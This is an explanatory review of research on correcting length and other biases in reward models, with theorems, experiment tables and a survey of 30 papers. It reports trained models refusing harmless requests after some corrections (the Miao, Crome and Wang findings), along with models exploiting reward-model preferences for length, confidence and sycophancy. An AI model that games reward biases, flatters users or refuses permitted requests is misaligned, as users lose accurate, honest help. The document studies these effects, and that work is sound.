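The paper's main theorem is that no score on a fixed set can in general distinguish between success, success with a side shift, substitution and overcorrection. The proof uses four starting models with the same reward model, true reward, correction and fixed set. They differ only in the correlations within their own answers. The next table applies the proof to length, confidence and quality, with all weights and β equal to 1 and changes in standard deviations.

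| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side shift |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every score on the fixed set is the same in all four rows because none of its inputs change. The scores would still match across rows if we knew the true reward of every answer in the set, or if we added more questions or cues to it.

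Confidence falls in the substitution row. Quality also falls, because the starting model's longer answers were better. The theorem therefore proves that a fixed set can miss harm, but in its example of substitution, the model does not rely more on a second cue.

Tests that only rank answers also miss changes in the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect on training as dividing β by c. If a correction halves the spread of the scores, ranking accuracy can stay the same while the trained model stays closer to its starting point.

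Fixed sets can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models by Wen and colleagues, in which accuracy on a standard benchmark correlated at 0.75 with performance when the reward model was used to select the best of several answers, and at 0.61 when it was used to train a language model. The theorem also relies on a fixed set that differs from the starting model's own answers. If developers instead sample the set from the starting model, they can estimate the result of training by weighting each answer by exp(R̃/β). The estimate is poor if training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

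The more direct solution is to sample answers from the models trained before and after the correction, then measure the true reward and every other cue of interest. By a second theorem, which follows almost immediately from the definitions, these measurements are enough to identify the outcome. In practice, developers need a substitute for the true reward and a list of cues, and they can rule out shifts only in the listed cues. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy across two or more starting models from different families.

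They also recommend trying weaker versions of the correction if the true reward falls. If one of these does better than the uncorrected reward, the original correction was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed useful information along with the bias.

### A length penalty and overconfident answers

The paper's main experiment uses Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

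R̃′ = R̃ − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

A token is a word or part of a word. The experiment used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs each. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score well compared with the others.

They then asked each model 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was right. They also tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. For sycophancy, they measured how often a model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user questioned it.

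| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers given up | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

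Here the AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. At λ = 8, the changes in length, confidence, TriviaQA accuracy and AUROC are statistically significant, but the change in sycophancy is not. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues treat TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and classify the result as harmful substitution.

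Overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase. The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52, which suggests that the four runs differed considerably.

### Whether the reward or the brevity raised confidence

The paper's interpretation is that confidence rose because the reward model still gave confident answers higher scores. Earlier research gives this some support. Reward models can score an answer higher when it states a higher confidence, and Fein and colleagues found that they can score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one. A separate audit of the same Skywork model found that it rewarded 10 of 17 tested attributes that a language model judge disfavoured, including triple spaces and an invented quotation.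 However, the audit did not test confidence, and the length-penalty experiment did not measure whether the reward model gave higher scores for confidence in the trained models' answers.

A simpler explanation is that hedges add tokens, so a length penalty discourages phrases like "I'm not certain, but it may have been" even if the reward model's score doesn't depend on confidence. This would also count as substitution under the paper's definitions, which depend only on whether confidence changed.

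Neither explanation fully accounts for the measurement. The models stated their confidence as a number, and a high number takes no fewer tokens than a low one. Training used ordinary prompts, so a change in how the models wrote general answers would have had to carry over to the probabilities they stated on TriviaQA.

The penalty was also crude, because its size did not depend on how much the reward model favoured length. Without a penalty, training added only 12 tokens to the average answer, although a 256-token limit during training may have kept the increase small. With λ = 4, the average was 188 tokens, close to the 192 before training, and the side effects were not clearly significant. The clear harm appeared at λ = 8, which made answers much shorter than before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence about excessive pressure for brevity than about removing a length bias.

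Research on reasoning models also suggests that the effect of a length penalty depends on how developers apply it. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply combining a length penalty with a reward for correct answers often lowers performance. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of accuracy to poor optimisation. Their training method shortened outputs by more than 70% and achieved higher accuracy than earlier methods. These models learned from rewards for correct answers, so the results may not apply directly to training with a reward model.

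Refusals could explain part of the fall in TriviaQA accuracy, since a refusal does not match the correct answer. Lamparth and colleagues did not count refusals but think an increase is unlikely. However, they also describe an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which models trained with the same kind of penalty gave overcautious refusals.

Several tests would help to separate these explanations:

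- Compare answers of equal length from the trained models and check whether the reward model prefers the more confident ones. Lamparth and colleagues suggest a test of this kind and expect it to support their interpretation.
- Keep the length penalty but remove the reward model's preference for confidence. If confidence still rises as much, brevity is the likelier cause.
- Fine-tune the original model on its own shorter answers, without a reward model, until its average length is 170 tokens. This would show how much brevity changes confidence and accuracy by itself.
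- Count refusals separately from wrong answers.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the reward model favours confidence, developers should correct for that as well, but a weaker length penalty may be enough if brevity is responsible. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) cites the paper, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with another reward model or a larger language model.

### Re-tests of two published corrections

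Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published length corrections on five reward models. The first, from 2025, fits a smooth curve to reward as a function of length and subtracts it. The second, by Fein and colleagues, removes a direction from the reward model's activations. Three researchers worked on both the second method and the re-test.

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The experiment used this selection instead of training a language model. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

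On AlpacaEval, the curve correction reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across pooled answers to all prompts. But the reward model is used to choose between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average rose from 0.103 to 0.116 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.096 on GSM8K. Pooled and within-prompt correlations can differ because some prompts call for longer answers, and those answers also tend to score higher.

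The next table shows the AlpacaEval results. The correlations are within prompts. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the answer chosen after the correction to the one chosen before it, adjusted for length.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, curve | Correlation, direction | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
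| Allen Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The curve correction left the four newer reward models favoring shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer ones on GSM8K. It made the selected AlpacaEval answers significantly worse for two reward models and better for two others, but all four differences were small. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with the Allen model and changed by less than one point with the others. Removing a direction worked better overall, but it produced the largest loss in the table, again with the Allen model.

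These results show that a correction can pass a pooled test and still leave a length bias that affects which answer the reward model selects. They don't show that the model switched to another cue, because the experiment measured only length. They are also a limited test of the curve correction, because the researchers did not tune its strength for each reward model. In the curve correction's original evaluation, language models trained on corrected rewards had length-controlled win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher than those trained on uncorrected rewards.

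### The survey of 30 papers

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to certify success.

| Evidence | Papers |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward appeared to rise, but important side shifts were unmeasured | 12 |
| Too little evidence to classify the outcome | 13 |

For two of the five papers in the first row, the evidence of harm comes from the re-tests. The second row includes Crome, which uses causal and neutral pairs, and product of experts for length. Crome's evaluation measured two possible side effects. Answers became slightly shorter, and refusals of harmless requests were 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common than with the ordinary reward model. None of the 30 papers measured confidence in the answers that the corrected reward produced.

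The survey sets a high standard of evidence, and a correction that hasn't been shown to meet it may still have worked. Even the re-tests fall short, since they did not measure side shifts. But the length-penalty experiment shows why one measure of quality may not be enough. MMLU accuracy stayed at about 61% while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the decline.

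### Other evidence of side shifts

Length and sycophancy are also correlated in some chat models' answers. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster in the sample to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt, perhaps because disagreement takes longer to explain. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement. However, the researchers found no reliable link between length and the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts on the poster.

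By contrast, in a 2026 experiment by Beigi and colleagues, training a model to exploit a reward model's bias toward either long answers or sycophancy made its answers both longer and more sycophantic. Correcting for one cue might therefore also reduce the other. Developers cannot assume that a length correction will affect sycophancy in the same direction for every reward model and starting model.

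Changing the training data can also have side effects on the reward model itself. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted preference pairs to reduce bias in a Gemma 2 9B reward model, and its accuracy on one group of easy safety questions fell by 44 percentage points. They traced the drop to giving less weight to pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal, which made the reward model more likely to favour refusals of harmless requests. They did not train a language model on this reward, so it is unclear how many more harmless requests such a model would refuse.
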